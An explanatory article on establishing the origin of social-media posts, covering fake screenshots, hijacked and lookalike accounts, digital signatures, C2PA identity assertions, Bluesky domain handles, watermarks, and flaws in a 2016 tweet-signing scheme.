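# Proving where a social-media post came from: signed text, watermarked images and the attacks on them

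## What has to be proved about a post

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and what happened to it afterwards. The word comes from art and history, where provenance helps people judge whether an object is authentic. Online, it includes who published a photograph, when, and after which edits. *Public content provenance for organizations*, a guide by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its British counterpart, advises public bodies and companies to keep such records for what they publish, because others will copy, shorten and rework it.

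Many readers never see a social-media post where its author published it. They see a screenshot on another platform, a repost, or a quotation in a news story. A screenshot shows the account's name, handle and portrait, but anyone can make an image that shows the same things. Digital signatures and hidden marks in images let the owner of an account attach a proof of origin, which a stranger can check without trusting whoever passed the post along. How much this proof helps depends on what is false about the fake.

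### What is false in a fake post

The simplest deception is a picture of a post that never existed. One long-lived example is an image of a tweet in which the astronaut Buzz Aldrin seems to confess that the Apollo 11 moon landing "was staged". It shows the date 6 November 2014 and 1,100 retweets. Schakohl (2021), in *Buzz Aldrin Did Not Tweet The Apollo 11 Moon Landing Was Faked*, found no such tweet on Aldrin's account or in archived copies of his timeline, got a flat denial from his representative, and traced the story to Huzlers, a satirical website.

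The same screenshot was circulating on Facebook again in March 2024, and it was harder to check this time. Lead Stories' *Buzz Aldrin Did NOT Post That 'The Apollo 11 Missions' Were 'Staged'* (2024) could not establish whether the date in the picture meant 6 November or 11 June, and the archived page it consulted for November did not go back far enough to settle the matter. It relied instead on searches that found nothing.

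Fact-checkers still test a supposed post by searching for it. In October 2026 an X account shared a supposed post by President Trump about attacks on oil refineries. For Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post A Truth Social Message* (2026), a reporter searched Trump's Truth Social account, an independent archive of his posts and two news search engines, and published the result six days after the fake appeared. Another fake from the same month was easier to identify because the picture showed the handle @notRealDonaldTrump, as Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post On Truth Social About 'Peter Girnus'* (2026) pointed out, but a careful forger would not make that mistake. An empty search result is also weak evidence, since a post that its author deleted leaves nothing on the account page either. *Posting with credibility in Micro-blogging systems using Digital Signatures and Watermarks* (Pitsilis and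 El-Hadedy, 2016), which proposed an early scheme for signing tweets, calls such fakes "hoax tweets" and lists several free websites that produce them to order.

Sometimes the post exists and the photograph in it is real, but the text misdescribes what the photograph shows. While Hurricane Sandy approached New York in October 2012, people shared a picture of black clouds over the Manhattan skyline. The fact-checking site Snopes identified it as a photograph of a thunderstorm on 28 April 2011, shot through a tinted window. In the same days, people also shared an altered picture of the Statue of Liberty under a huge storm cloud. It was a 2010 montage of an ordinary photograph of the statue and a stormy sky over Nebraska, and Facebook users had reposted it more than 142,000 times, according to International Business Times' *Statue Of Liberty In Hurricane Sandy Photo Goes Viral In NYC*.

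Gupta, Lamba and colleagues, in *Faking Sandy*, collected 10,350 tweets that linked to eight fake pictures of Hurricane Sandy. Retweets made up 86% of these, and only 11% of the links between retweeter and source matched a follower relationship on Twitter. So most people who spread the pictures apparently got them from accounts they did not follow, and probably knew little about the source.

A lookalike account publishes real posts under a misleading name. In July 2026 India's Ministry of External Affairs warned about @MEABharat, an X account with no connection to the ministry. It had over 19,000 followers and reposted material from government ministries, the prime minister's office and the president, according to the Indian news agency IANS in *MEA Warns of Fake X Account Impersonating Ministry* (2026). Much of what its followers read was therefore genuine, which presumably made the account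 more convincing. When an account is hijacked, even the handle is genuine. Endicott's *Clippy is back in the news for a very strange reason* (2026) reported that thieves used Microsoft's X account to promote a cryptocurrency.

In the remaining case, the rightful owner of an account posts a false picture. In January 2026 the account of Kristi Noem, the US Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney in Minnesota. About half an hour later the official White House account posted a version that showed Levy Armstrong in tears. Her lawyer, who was there, said she had not cried. *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) describes how White House officials defended the post against criticism. Nobody had broken into the account or imitated it. It is less clear which software added the tears. Google hides a mark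 called SynthID in images from its AI tools, and reporters for The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) ran Google's detector on the picture. The detector first flagged it as AI-edited, but rated it authentic in a later test.

### Four questions

People who ask whether a post is "real" may be asking which account published it, whether anyone has changed it since, when it appeared, or whether AI made or altered the image. The four answers are independent, and each exposes different fakes. The table assumes that the reader can get a trustworthy answer.

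| Deception | Which account? | Changed since? | When? | AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated screenshot | Exposes it | No help | No help | No help if the fake is plain text |
| Real photograph, false words | No help | No help | Exposes an old picture, given an early record of it | No help |
| Lookalike account | Exposes it | No help | No help | No help |
| Hijacked account | No help | No help | Helps once the owner knows when the theft happened | No help |
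| Altered image from the real owner | No help | Exposes it only by comparison with the original | No help | Exposes it if AI did the work |

Knowing the publishing account would settle the case of the Aldrin tweet only if Aldrin signed every post, because a screenshot without a signature would then be suspect at once. If he signed half of his posts, a reader would learn nothing from a missing signature.

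The question about changes is meant for a case missing from the examples above, in which somebody edits a genuine post as it circulates, perhaps by removing a "not", raising a price or swapping one picture for another. The answer also depends on which version the check starts from. The arrest photograph was altered before the White House posted it, so a check that starts from the White House post finds nothing wrong, while one that starts from Noem's post half an hour earlier finds the difference immediately.

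A dated record can prove that a photograph existed by that date, but not when it was taken. A reliable record from April 2011 proves that the skyline photograph cannot show a storm of October 2012. But someone who registers an old photograph today gets a valid record with today's date, which doesn't show how old the photograph is. And none of the four questions would reveal that a photograph with the right date was taken in the wrong place.

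The question of whether AI was used gets the most public attention, but checking for AI would have caught none of the Sandy pictures described above. The skyline was an ordinary photograph, and the Statue of Liberty montage was made with ordinary image editing. AI can also be used harmlessly in an honest picture, so finding it does not by itself show that the picture is deceptive.

### Hashes, keys and marks

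A hash is a short value of fixed length that a computer calculates from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns input of any length into 256 bits. If one character of the input changes, the result is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result.

A key pair consists of two linked numbers or sets of numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. The owner computes a digital signature from the private key and the hash of a message, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message.

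A version with tiny numbers shows how this works. Suppose an election office wants to sign the post "Polls close at 8".

1. The office hashes the words. For this toy hash, count A as 1, B as 2 and so on up to Z as 26, add up the letters and the digit, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. The sum is 157 and the remainder is 25.
2. The office signs the hash. Its private key is 7, so it raises 25 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and again keeps the remainder. That gives 31, which it publishes next to the post as the signature.
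3. A reader checks it. The public key is the pair 3 and 33, so the reader raises 31 to the third power, which makes 29,791, and divides by 33. The remainder is 25. The reader then hashes the words of the post, also gets 25, and accepts.

Suppose someone changes the 8 to a 9 but keeps the original signature. The altered text hashes to 26, but the signature still yields 25, so the check fails. To pass the check, the forger needs a signature that matches 26, and computing one requires the private key.

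This example uses RSA, the method that Pitsilis and El-Hadedy used, but with numbers too small to protect anything. Anyone could guess the 7, and the toy hash stays the same if two letters are swapped. Real RSA keys contain numbers hundreds of digits long. A full-size signature also fails when the text changes, even if the change is as harmless as an extra space.

The reader in the example had to know that 3 and 33 belonged to the election office. An impostor can generate a key pair in a moment and publish it under any name, so somebody has to vouch for the link between the key and the name. A certificate does this with a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation or product. It usually comes from a certificate authority, a company or agency that checks such claims. Similarly, a trusted timestamp vouches for a date. An outside party signs the hash of a document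 together with the time. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security stresses the need for an outside party in both cases, because organisations that vouch for their own records are unlikely to gain much trust by it.

Images offer more places to put evidence. One is metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture, such as the camera model and the time of exposure. Metadata alone is weak proof because anyone with the right software can edit it. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish ordinary metadata from signed metadata, where any tampering breaks the signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the leading standard for signed metadata. A screenshot loses both kinds because it copies only the picture.

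A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture itself, through small changes to the pixels that people do not see. Robust watermarks outlast resizing and compression, and can get through a screenshot. They have room for little information, often just a number that leads to a fuller record elsewhere, and detection is a matter of probability, so a detector will sometimes miss a mark or find one that is not there. (A logo across the corner of a photograph is a visible watermark, and people remove or fake those easily.)

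Software computes a fingerprint from how an image looks, without adding anything to the image, and compares it with a database of known pictures. Near-copies get equal or nearly equal fingerprints. Shrinking the skyline photograph slightly changes its hash entirely but hardly changes its fingerprint. If a database had held the picture of April 2011, a fingerprint search could have traced the Sandy tweets back to it. But different pictures can also produce matching fingerprints, so Young and colleagues want a person to look at possible matches.

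The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security does not count watermarks as a provenance mechanism, whereas Young and colleagues, in the Microsoft study, treat them as one of three core technologies. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Young and colleagues mostly want watermarks to lead back to a signed record that has been separated from its file, and the signature still provides the proof.

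### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show that the content is true.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these bytes, which is less than people tend to assume. The signer is normally the key's owner, but may be a thief or a disgruntled employee. The bytes are the text and the image file, and the calculation doesn't check them against the scene in front of the camera. A person who sincerely believed the Sandy skyline image was real could have signed it, and the signature would have been valid. So would a White House signature on the altered arrest photograph. If Aldrin had really posted his confession and signed it, readers would know that the words came from the holder of his key, but not whether the claim about the Moon was true.

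Both the Microsoft study and the government guide make this point. For Young and colleagues, trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security compares proof of origin to a notary, who confirms who is signing a paper and records when, and it leaves the reader to judge whether the content is true. Proof of origin still stops the Aldrin screenshot from serving as evidence about Aldrin, and it makes it hard for an account's owner to disown a post that turned out badly.

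A missing signature proves even less, at least for now, because most honest posts don't have one. Jeremy Carrasco, who makes videos debunking AI fakes, told Huamani in January 2026 that he didn't expect C2PA to be widely used for at least another year. Until signing is common, a reader who assumes every unsigned post is fake will be wrong about most of them.

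## Linking a signing key to a named account

A signature can be tied to an account only if someone vouches that the public key belongs to that account and a stranger can find out who vouched for it. A service can register account owners and manage their keys. A certificate authority can examine an organisation's papers, or a company can test whether a person controls a social-media account. The owner of an internet domain can publish a key there without anyone's approval. These methods check different things, and the differences matter most when a thief gets into the account.

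### A service that registers users

Pitsilis and El-Hadedy built their scheme for signing tweets around a trusted third party, a service that users rely on to register keys, sign messages or vouch for identities. In their protocol, the account owner sends this service both the public and the private key. In the working version, a website called SignTweet, users signed up with their Twitter login and the site generated both keys. They then wrote their tweets on the site, which signed them and passed them on to Twitter. The site also published each tweet with its signature and public key, so that anyone could verify the signature with other software.

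This spares users from handling keys, and the Twitter login ties each key to an account. But readers get the public key from the same operator that holds the private keys, so a dishonest operator, or anyone who broke into its database, could sign as any registered user and pass the check. Pitsilis and El-Hadedy add that the service could run on the user's own computer with no loss of security. That would probably be safer, since no outsider would have the private key, but readers would then need someone else to vouch for the public key.

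### Certificates and trust lists

A certificate authority vouches for the public key and never needs the private one. Readers check a signature with software called a validator, which reports the result and uses a trust list, a published list of accepted issuers or signers. Web browsers similarly accept a small number of root authorities, which vouch for other authorities, which vouch for individual sites.

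The C2PA Trust List contains authorities that issue certificates to products, such as cameras and editing apps, that conform to C2PA's rules, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. It is not a list of trustworthy publishers. A product uses its certificate to sign a manifest, which is C2PA's record of a file's origin and edits. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* says that these signatures have represented a machine since version 2.0 of the standard, and recommends using specifications from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, to name a person or an organisation. So if a ministry publishes a photograph with a valid C2PA signature, the signature may show only which app exported the file, and an impostor who uses the same app gets an equally valid signature.

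The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, maintains a list of verified news publishers. Early publishers on it include the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, and the news agency AFP. A publisher must pass two separate checks to be listed. The IPTC verifies the publisher, and one of a handful of approved authorities normally issues the certificate after confirming that the organisation is registered and that the applicant acts on its behalf. The name in the certificate must match the name the IPTC verified, and no other publisher on the list may use it.

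The IPTC rules of November 2026 also keep off the list any certificate that a software vendor uses to sign for many customers, as some vendors do, because listing it would let every one of those customers pass as a verified news publisher. A certificate normally stays on the list after it expires, so that readers can still check old articles. Even a revoked certificate may stay. Revocation is the announcement that a certificate must no longer be trusted, for example because somebody stole the key. Validators therefore have to look up revocation separately.

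These checks are thorough, and the IPTC keeps them separate from any judgement of a publisher's editorial position. But they suit organisations with registration papers and technical staff, and the IPTC calls its own requirements potentially restrictive. The certificate names an organisation, not an account, so a reader who has confirmed that AFP signed a photograph still doesn't know whether a given X account belongs to AFP. This hardly matters if the reader only wants to check the photograph.

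### Checking control of an account

The identity assertion is a signed statement inside a C2PA manifest that names the person, organisation or account behind the content. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which hosts the Creator Assertions Working Group, has ratified version 1.1 of its specification and has version 1.2 in draft.

An organisation can sign an identity assertion with its own certificate. Most individuals have none, so they can turn to an identity claims aggregator, a company that checks their accounts and vouches for the result. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes the procedure for a user named Alice:

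1. Alice proves to the aggregator that she controls an account, for example by logging in to it. The aggregator stores the result and the time.
2. Later she finishes a picture. Her editing program prepares a small package of data, tied to the picture by its hash, and sends it to the aggregator with a token that identifies Alice.
3. The aggregator adds the account details it stored earlier, signs the whole and sends it back.
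4. The program puts this into the manifest and adds its own signature.

Alice never signs anything herself. The hash keeps anyone from moving her assertion from one picture to another, because the hash would not match the new picture.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* gives an example of what a validator finds in the file. The user in the example has connected four accounts. The entries below are for the Instagram account, except the last two, which apply to the whole assertion.

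| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| type | cawg.social_media | The user showed control of an account. Other types cover identity documents, websites, memberships or jobs, and crypto wallets |
| username | xyz | The account's name on the service |
| uri | The web address of xyz's Instagram profile | Where to find the account |
| verifiedAt | 8 October 2024, 18:04 UTC | When the check took place |
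| provider | Instagram | The service that hosts the account |
| issuer | An identifier on one of Adobe's domains | The aggregator that signed |
| validFrom | 29 April 2025, 17:34 UTC | When this credential became valid |

The aggregator vouched in April for a check it had made more than six months earlier, in October, and in the meantime xyz could have sold the account or lost it to a thief. The LinkedIn entry in the same example has the username "J Smith", which thousands of people could claim, so the profile address is a better guide. The Creator Assertions Working Group also warns of names that imitate others with lookalike letters, and encourages developers to recognise known people by their unique identifiers rather than their display names.

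Everything in the table depends on the issuer, which in this example is a decentralised identifier (DID), a kind of identifier that people can create without applying to a central office. Some DIDs are little more than a public key written out as text, so a forger can create one in a moment. He could then sign an assertion with the type "social media", the provider X and the White House's username. The signature would be valid, but it would prove only that the owner of the new DID had signed the assertion.

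For this reason, the software described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* accepts an aggregator only if its exact identifier is on a list drawn up by the operator. The list is empty by default. However, an unknown issuer does not make the rest of the manifest invalid, so a picture from an approved app can still get the overall result "trusted" while carrying a self-issued claim that it comes from the White House. The software omits the code for a valid identity and adds a note about the unknown issuer, but whether a reader learns of this depends on how the viewing app presents it.

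### Domain names on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that other apps also use. Bluesky usernames, called handles, are internet domain names. For example, the Tor Project's handle is @torproject.org. Users who don't own a domain get a name under bsky.social. Each handle is linked to a DID (decentralized identifier), which stays the same when the handle changes.

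To find an account's public key, software first looks up the handle, which is a domain name, to get the account's permanent identifier (DID). The domain's owner has placed the DID either in the domain's technical records or in a file on the website. The software then uses the DID to find a document containing the public key and the address of the server that hosts the account. The AT Protocol's *Handle* specification requires this document to name the handle too, because a link in only one direction does not prove that the handle belongs to the account. Most accounts use a public directory called PLC, and the PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) says that its server does not check handles. Anyone can therefore register an identity that claims to be @torproject.org, but only someone who controls the domain can make it point back to that identity.

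An organisation with a well-known website can do all this in a few minutes, and no official has to approve it. Bluesky (2025) reported that over 270,000 accounts had done so by April 2025. The method works only if the reader knows the right domain. *Onions in the ATmosphere* (Syverson and Gerakines, 2026) cites Alexios Mantzarlis's finding from late 2024 that 44 of Bluesky's 100 most-followed accounts had a lookalike. While writing the paper, Syverson and Gerakines came across @torproject.bsky.social and thought somebody at the Tor Project might have set it up, but nobody there had.

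A thief who takes control of a domain's records can also point the handle to his own DID and have that DID name the handle in return, so that the link holds in both directions. The owner keeps the original DID and its key, and if the thief's DID is in the PLC directory, its entry there is permanent evidence. But a reader would have to look for that entry, and Syverson and Gerakines knew of no easy tool for users to check even the ordinary two-way link. They wrote a browser extension that checks the link for some handles.

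### Verification badges and their reach

Bluesky introduced a badge in April 2025 because many readers will not check domain names. It gives the badge to accounts it considers authentic and notable. It also appoints organisations as trusted verifiers, which can award the badge directly, as the New York Times does for its journalists. Readers can tap the badge to see who awarded it.

Few Bluesky accounts have a verification badge. Syverson and Gerakines counted 7,835 among 45 million accounts, or about one in 5,700. Bluesky had verified 6,694 of these, and nineteen other verifiers, nearly all news or journalism organisations, had verified the remaining 1,141. The number also seems to be growing slowly. Only 14 more accounts received badges in the week before 2 December 2026, when Bluesky had 48 million accounts, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*.

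Syverson and Gerakines attribute the low share only partly to the system's youth. If the test is easy enough for ordinary honest people, an attacker with more resources can probably pass it too. And if everyone had a badge, it would confirm only that an account belongs to whoever owns it, while a reader looking for the actor Mark Hamill wants to know which Mark Hamill that is. Syverson and Gerakines would prefer verifiers who are trusted only in their own field, so that the New York Times could vouch for its reporters but not for arbitrary users. The person being verified would also have to accept the label.

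The European project Eurosky has started something similar. Its *mu Trusted Verifier Program* guidelines reject notability as a subjective test and let employers, universities, parties and professional networks verify their own members. By November 2026, according to bskycheck's *Eurosky and Mu Statistics*, Eurosky's 16 verifiers had approved 10,403 accounts, more than Syverson and Gerakines had counted for Bluesky. But these badges appear in Eurosky's app, Mu, and not in Bluesky's app. Like any trust list, they help only readers whose software accepts them.

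A badge is also attached to the account rather than to individual posts, so it stays in place when a thief posts from the account. A forger can add the badge to a fake screenshot.

### Who holds the private key

The simplest arrangement is for the platform to hold the key. Bluesky's hosting servers normally do this and sign whatever a logged-in user posts. Users can't lose the key because they never handle it, but anyone who gets into an account can sign posts as its owner.

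The security of a separate signing service depends heavily on how users log in. SignTweet accepted the Twitter login, so a person with a stolen Twitter password could have signed tweets there too. A separate password would have helped. With an aggregator, a separate password is not enough, because the intruder can open his own profile there and pass the check for the hijacked account while he controls it. A careful reader might notice that the check is only minutes old, or that the owner's other accounts are missing from the profile.

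Someone who has only the account password cannot sign with a key stored on the owner's device. The owner has to protect the key from malware and keep a spare. This arrangement is awkward for a newsroom where twenty people post from one account, so the newsroom will probably want its own signing server with separate staff logins. The Creator Assertions Working Group recommends protecting keys with special hardware or cloud services, and revoking them quickly if theft is suspected. It advises against storing a person's credentials on ordinary cameras, since these often cannot tell one user from another.

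Bluesky accounts in the PLC directory have some protection because the key that signs posts can be different from the one that controls the identity. Up to five ranked rotation keys can change an account's entries, including its signing key. Suppose Alice has listed her own rotation key first and her hosting company's second, and a thief steals the company's key and uses it to remove hers. According to the PLC Directory, she then has 72 hours to sign a new entry that continues from the last genuine one. Because her key ranks higher, the directory accepts her entry and cancels the thief's. She cannot do this after 72 hours, or at all if only the company ever held rotation keys. Recovery gives her the account back but does not remove copies of what the thief posted in the meantime.

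### Two hijacked accounts

In April 2013 intruders used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. Pitsilis and El-Hadedy blame the fall mainly on trading programs that read social media and reacted before anyone could find out what had happened. They classify the case as a "hack tweet", sent from a real account, and expect stronger login security to deal with such cases. They designed their signatures to counter fabricated screenshots.

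Signatures could still have exposed the AP tweet if the AP had kept its key where the intruders could not reach it with the Twitter login, had signed all its earlier tweets, and had announced that it would continue to do so. The false tweet would then have been the only one without a valid signature. Human readers might have missed this, but a trading program could have checked the signature automatically before placing an order. If Twitter or a service like SignTweet had held the key, the intruders could have produced a valid signature, and a program that checked it would have been even more likely to sell.

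In January 2024 the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) falsely announced that the agency had approved funds that hold bitcoin. The actual approval came the next day. The intruders had taken over the phone number connected to the account and used it to reset the password, and two-factor login was switched off. This makes a signing service look riskier than it did in the AP case. If the SEC had used a service that had a separate password but sent reset codes to the same phone number, the intruders could have signed the announcement too. A key in a hardware device at the agency would have been safe from them. Investors were expecting the approval that week, so few would have been suspicious of a missing signature unless the SEC had regularly signed its posts.

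A signature can expose a hijacker only if signing requires something the hijacker did not get by taking over the account. When the platform holds the key, whoever controls the account can almost always sign. The owner may then be worse off than without signatures, because the false post carries proof that it came from the account.

### The danger to anonymous speakers

Attaching an author's identity to a file can put the author in danger. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* draws many of its examples from C2PA's own assessment of possible harms. If a government issued digital certificates to all its citizens and a law required journalists to attach their identity to what they publish, the authorities could use the certificates to suppress or persecute journalists. Someone who tested C2PA on an election observation mission similarly worried that metadata identifying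 a particular smartphone could reveal its owner. Partly because of such risks, C2PA removed people's identity from its core standard in January 2024, and the Creator Assertions Working Group took up the subject a month later.

Supporters reply that nobody has to use the identity assertion. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, C2PA on its own records only which tools someone used and when, leaving the creator completely anonymous, and the assertion contains only what creators choose to disclose.

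This is mostly right as a description of the file format, since a manifest is valid without an identity assertion. But the promise of complete anonymity goes too far. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) say that a C2PA product can record GPS data if the hardware provides it, and the location of a photograph taken at home could identify someone even if the manifest doesn't name them.

A name is also hard to remove once it has been recorded. The Creator Assertions Working Group gives the example of Jane, who films violence at a protest with a device that records her identity. A human rights organisation verifies the footage and removes her name before publication. But her original file still contains it, and C2PA's rules call for a note in the published version that something has been removed. If an aggregator vouched for her, it may also have kept the hash that connects her to the footage.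 On Bluesky, the PLC Directory keeps a permanent public record of every handle an account has had, so a user who started under her real name and later switched to a pseudonym remains easy to identify.

The reply that signing is optional is weakest where readers or platforms penalise people for staying anonymous. The World Privacy Forum reports concern that people will come to distrust content without C2PA data and those who made it. This wouldn't harm a ministry or a news agency, which wants readers to know who is speaking, but a dissident may have to choose between being believed and being safe. If an app flagged every unsigned post as doubtful, users would have little real choice about signing.

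## Signing the words, the time and the picture together

Once readers can tell who owns each key, the owner of an account has to decide what to sign. A post includes an account name, a time and often a picture as well as its words, and anyone who can change one of these without invalidating the signature can build a fake out of genuine parts. Pitsilis and El-Hadedy ran into this problem in 2016 and fixed most of it in the same paper. Their scheme is now mainly of historical interest, but it is small enough to work through completely.

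### The scheme of 2016

Users first registered with a trusted third party, which held their private keys. A tweet without pictures then took three steps:

1. The user sends the words to the service.
2. The service hashes the words and signs the hash with the user's private key. Pitsilis and El-Hadedy call the result the tweet's key-code.
3. The service posts the words on Twitter with the key-code beside them.

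A reader gets the user's public key from the service and uses it to check the key-code against the words on the screen. In the election office's example, 31 would be the key-code of "Polls close at 8".

The key-code depends only on the words. If the office posts the same sentence before two elections, the key-code is 31 both times, so a screenshot of the old post with a new date passes the check.

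For a tweet with a picture, the service also hides the key-code in the picture as a watermark. The reader's software takes the key-code from the tweet and checks whether the picture contains it. This can confirm that a picture belongs to a given tweet, but it cannot identify which tweet a stray picture came from. In return, nobody has to store the unmarked original for comparison, which Pitsilis and El-Hadedy count as a gain in security.

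But the picture is unsigned in this version. The key-code is public, so a forger who can use the watermarking method could presumably hide it in any picture. The paper does not discuss this forgery, but it does deal with another that requires no watermarking software.

### Mixing two genuine posts

The attack requires an account that posts the same words twice with different pictures. Suppose a city posts "The harbour bridge is closed" on 3 March with a photograph of floodwater on the road, and posts the same sentence on 9 May with a photograph of a wide crack in a pillar. Identical words produce the same hash and therefore the same key-code, so both photographs contain the same watermark.

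An attacker combines the sentence, the date of 3 March and the photograph of the crack. The reader's software finds a valid key-code for the words and the same key-code in the picture, so it accepts the post. The post makes it look as if the city knew about the crack two months before it did. The city cannot use its signature to refute the fake, because every signed part of the post is genuine.

The sentence and the picture of the crack did appear together in May. Only the date is false, and the key-code does not cover it. The attack would have failed if the city had written "closed again" in May, because the watermark in the May picture would not have matched the March words. But accounts that announce road closures, train delays or storm warnings often reuse the same wording.

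### The repair and its gap

The improved version adds the time to the words and signs the picture as well:

1. The user sends the service the words, the time and the picture.
2. The service joins the time to the words, hashes them together and signs the hash. The result can be called the text code.
3. The service hides the text code in the picture.
4. It hashes the marked picture and signs that hash too, which gives a picture code.
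5. It posts the words, the time and the marked picture. The text code and the picture code, written one after the other, form the new key-code.

The service has to add the watermark before it hashes the picture, because the watermark changes the file. For the same reason, the watermark cannot contain the hash of the watermarked picture. If a tweet has several pictures, the service adds a picture code for each.

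The city's two posts now have different text codes because their dates differ. If the attacker again puts the photograph of the crack under the March words and date, he can copy the text code from the March post and the picture code from the May post. The reader's software gets these results:

| Check | Result for the mixed post |
|---|---|
| Does the text code match the words and the date? | Yes, all three come from the March post |
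| Does the picture code match the picture? | Yes, both come from the May post |
| Does the picture contain the text code as a watermark? | No, it contains the text code of the May post |

Both signatures are valid, and only the watermark reveals the fake. Pitsilis and El-Hadedy make the watermark check part of verification, so the scheme works if the reader's software carries out every step. A program that checks only the signatures will accept the mixed post. The attacker then doesn't need repeated words and can pair any text the account has signed with any picture it has signed, such as a message of condolence with a photograph from a staff party.

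Losing the watermark is almost as bad as not checking it. Social networks often change the size or quality of the pictures they display, as C2PA points out in its guidance for developers. This changes the file, so the picture code no longer matches, and severe changes may also destroy the watermark. An honest post and a mixed post could then both have a valid text code, a failed picture code and no watermark. A reader relying on these checks would have to reject both posts or accept both.

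### One signature for the whole post

The gap closes if the account puts everything into one record and signs the record once. For the city's first post, the record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Account | The city's handle and its permanent identifier |
| Text | The harbour bridge is closed |
| Time | 2026-03-03, 08:15 UTC |
| Picture 1 | SHA-256 hash of the flood photograph |

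With H for the hash function, the signature is:

signature = Sign(private key, H(account, text, time, H(picture)))

If the attacker swaps the picture, its hash changes, so the record changes and the March signature no longer matches. The May signature doesn't match either, because it covers the May date. He can't reuse a signature from just one part, because the parts aren't signed separately. A C2PA manifest works the same way, with a signed list that contains the hashes of the individual statements about a file.

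When one signature covers the words, the time and the picture's hash, the watermark no longer has to tie them together. It can instead lead people from a stray copy of the picture back to the signed record. Readers can also check the text without the picture, because the record contains only the picture's hash. But the hash no longer matches once a platform recompresses the picture, so a reader who wants to check the picture needs the original file or some other link to it.

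The signed record should include the account because several accounts may share one key. Without the account in the record, if a city's press office used the same key for the city and the mayor, a forger could pass off a statement by one as the other's. A reply's record should also identify the post it answers. Otherwise, someone could move a signed "Yes, absolutely" under a different question.

The fields also need clear boundaries. The 2016 paper adds the time to the end of the text without specifying a format for it. If the software writes hours without a leading zero, "Polls close at 1" posted at 10:15 and "Polls close at 11" posted at 0:15 both become "Polls close at 110:15", so one signature is valid for both posts. Labelled fields or a fixed-length time prevent this.

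### The prototype and the length of signatures

SignTweet, the working version of the scheme, handled only text. Pitsilis and El-Hadedy left the watermarks for future work. Their paper reports no test of whether a marked picture would have survived Twitter's processing, no attempt to break the system, and no figures on speed or the number of users. To let visitors see how verification worked, the site showed the words, the signature and the public key in editable boxes, so they could change a letter and try the check again.

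SignTweet also left out the hash. Pitsilis and El-Hadedy argue that tweets are already short, and that hashing a very short message produces a signature too long to be practical on Twitter. The second claim is wrong, because the length of an RSA signature depends on the key. In the toy example, where the last step is always to divide by 33 and keep the remainder, every signature is a number from 0 to 32, however long the message is. A 2048-bit key always gives a 256-byte signature. Leaving out the hash can only add to the length, since a text too long for one RSA calculation has to be split into pieces, each with its own 256-byte signature. Length hardly mattered for SignTweet anyway, because it kept the signatures on its own website and sent Twitter only the words.

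Hashing also helps prevent a forger from combining two valid signatures into a third without the private key. With the toy key, the signature for 2 is 29 and the signature for 3 is 9. Multiplying 29 by 9 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 30, which is a valid signature for 6. If the numbers are hashes, the forger still has to find a text whose hash is 6, which is easy with the toy hash but infeasible with a real one. Standard RSA software also blocks the trick by adding padding, a fixed structure around the message, but the paper does not say whether SignTweet used any. The danger was probably small in practice, because multiplying the numbers that represent two English sentences almost always gives gibberish.

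Some newer methods produce much shorter signatures than RSA, and others much longer ones. The table shows how these signatures would fit into a 280-character post. Base64 is a common way to write data in ordinary characters, using four characters for every three bytes.

| Method | Bytes | Characters in base64 | Space left in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 | 86, or 88 with filler signs at the end | About 194 characters |
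| RSA with a 2048-bit key | 256 | 344 | None |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 3,228 | None, and the signature alone would fill twelve posts |

Ed25519 uses elliptic curves, unlike RSA, and ML-DSA-44 is meant to withstand quantum computers. A draft standard for signed e-mail by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, requires receiving software to support RSA, Ed25519 and ML-DSA-44. C2PA recommends elliptic-curve keys and accepts 2048-bit RSA as the alternative.

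With RSA, the improved scheme of 2016 would have needed 688 characters for a tweet with one picture and 1,720 for a tweet with four. A single signature over the whole record stays the same length however many pictures there are. Even so, an Ed25519 signature would fill nearly a third of a post with characters meaningless to readers, which is a good reason to put it somewhere else.

### Fixing the text before hashing

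A signature also fails if the reader hashes a slightly different text, which can happen without any bad intent. Some systems end a line with one invisible character and others with two. A platform may remove spaces at the end of a post or replace a web address with a short link. In Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, the letter é can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on the screen but are stored as different bytes, so their hashes differ. An honest post would then fail the check, and the reader might take it for a forgery.

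The signer and the reader need to convert the text to the same form before they hash it. They could agree to use one kind of line break, put all letters in one Unicode form and write out shortened links in full. Signing the full address is also better because whoever runs the link shortener could later send readers elsewhere.

Rules that ignore too much are dangerous, though. If the software removed all spaces before hashing, "The mayor is now here" and "The mayor is nowhere" would have the same signature.

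E-mail has long had this problem, because mail servers may "correct" a message that does not follow the standards and so break its signature. Clayton and colleagues therefore require the sender to convert line breaks and apply any encoding before computing the hash, and then to send the converted message instead of the original. In general, they want the sender to sign a message in the form the recipient's software will receive.

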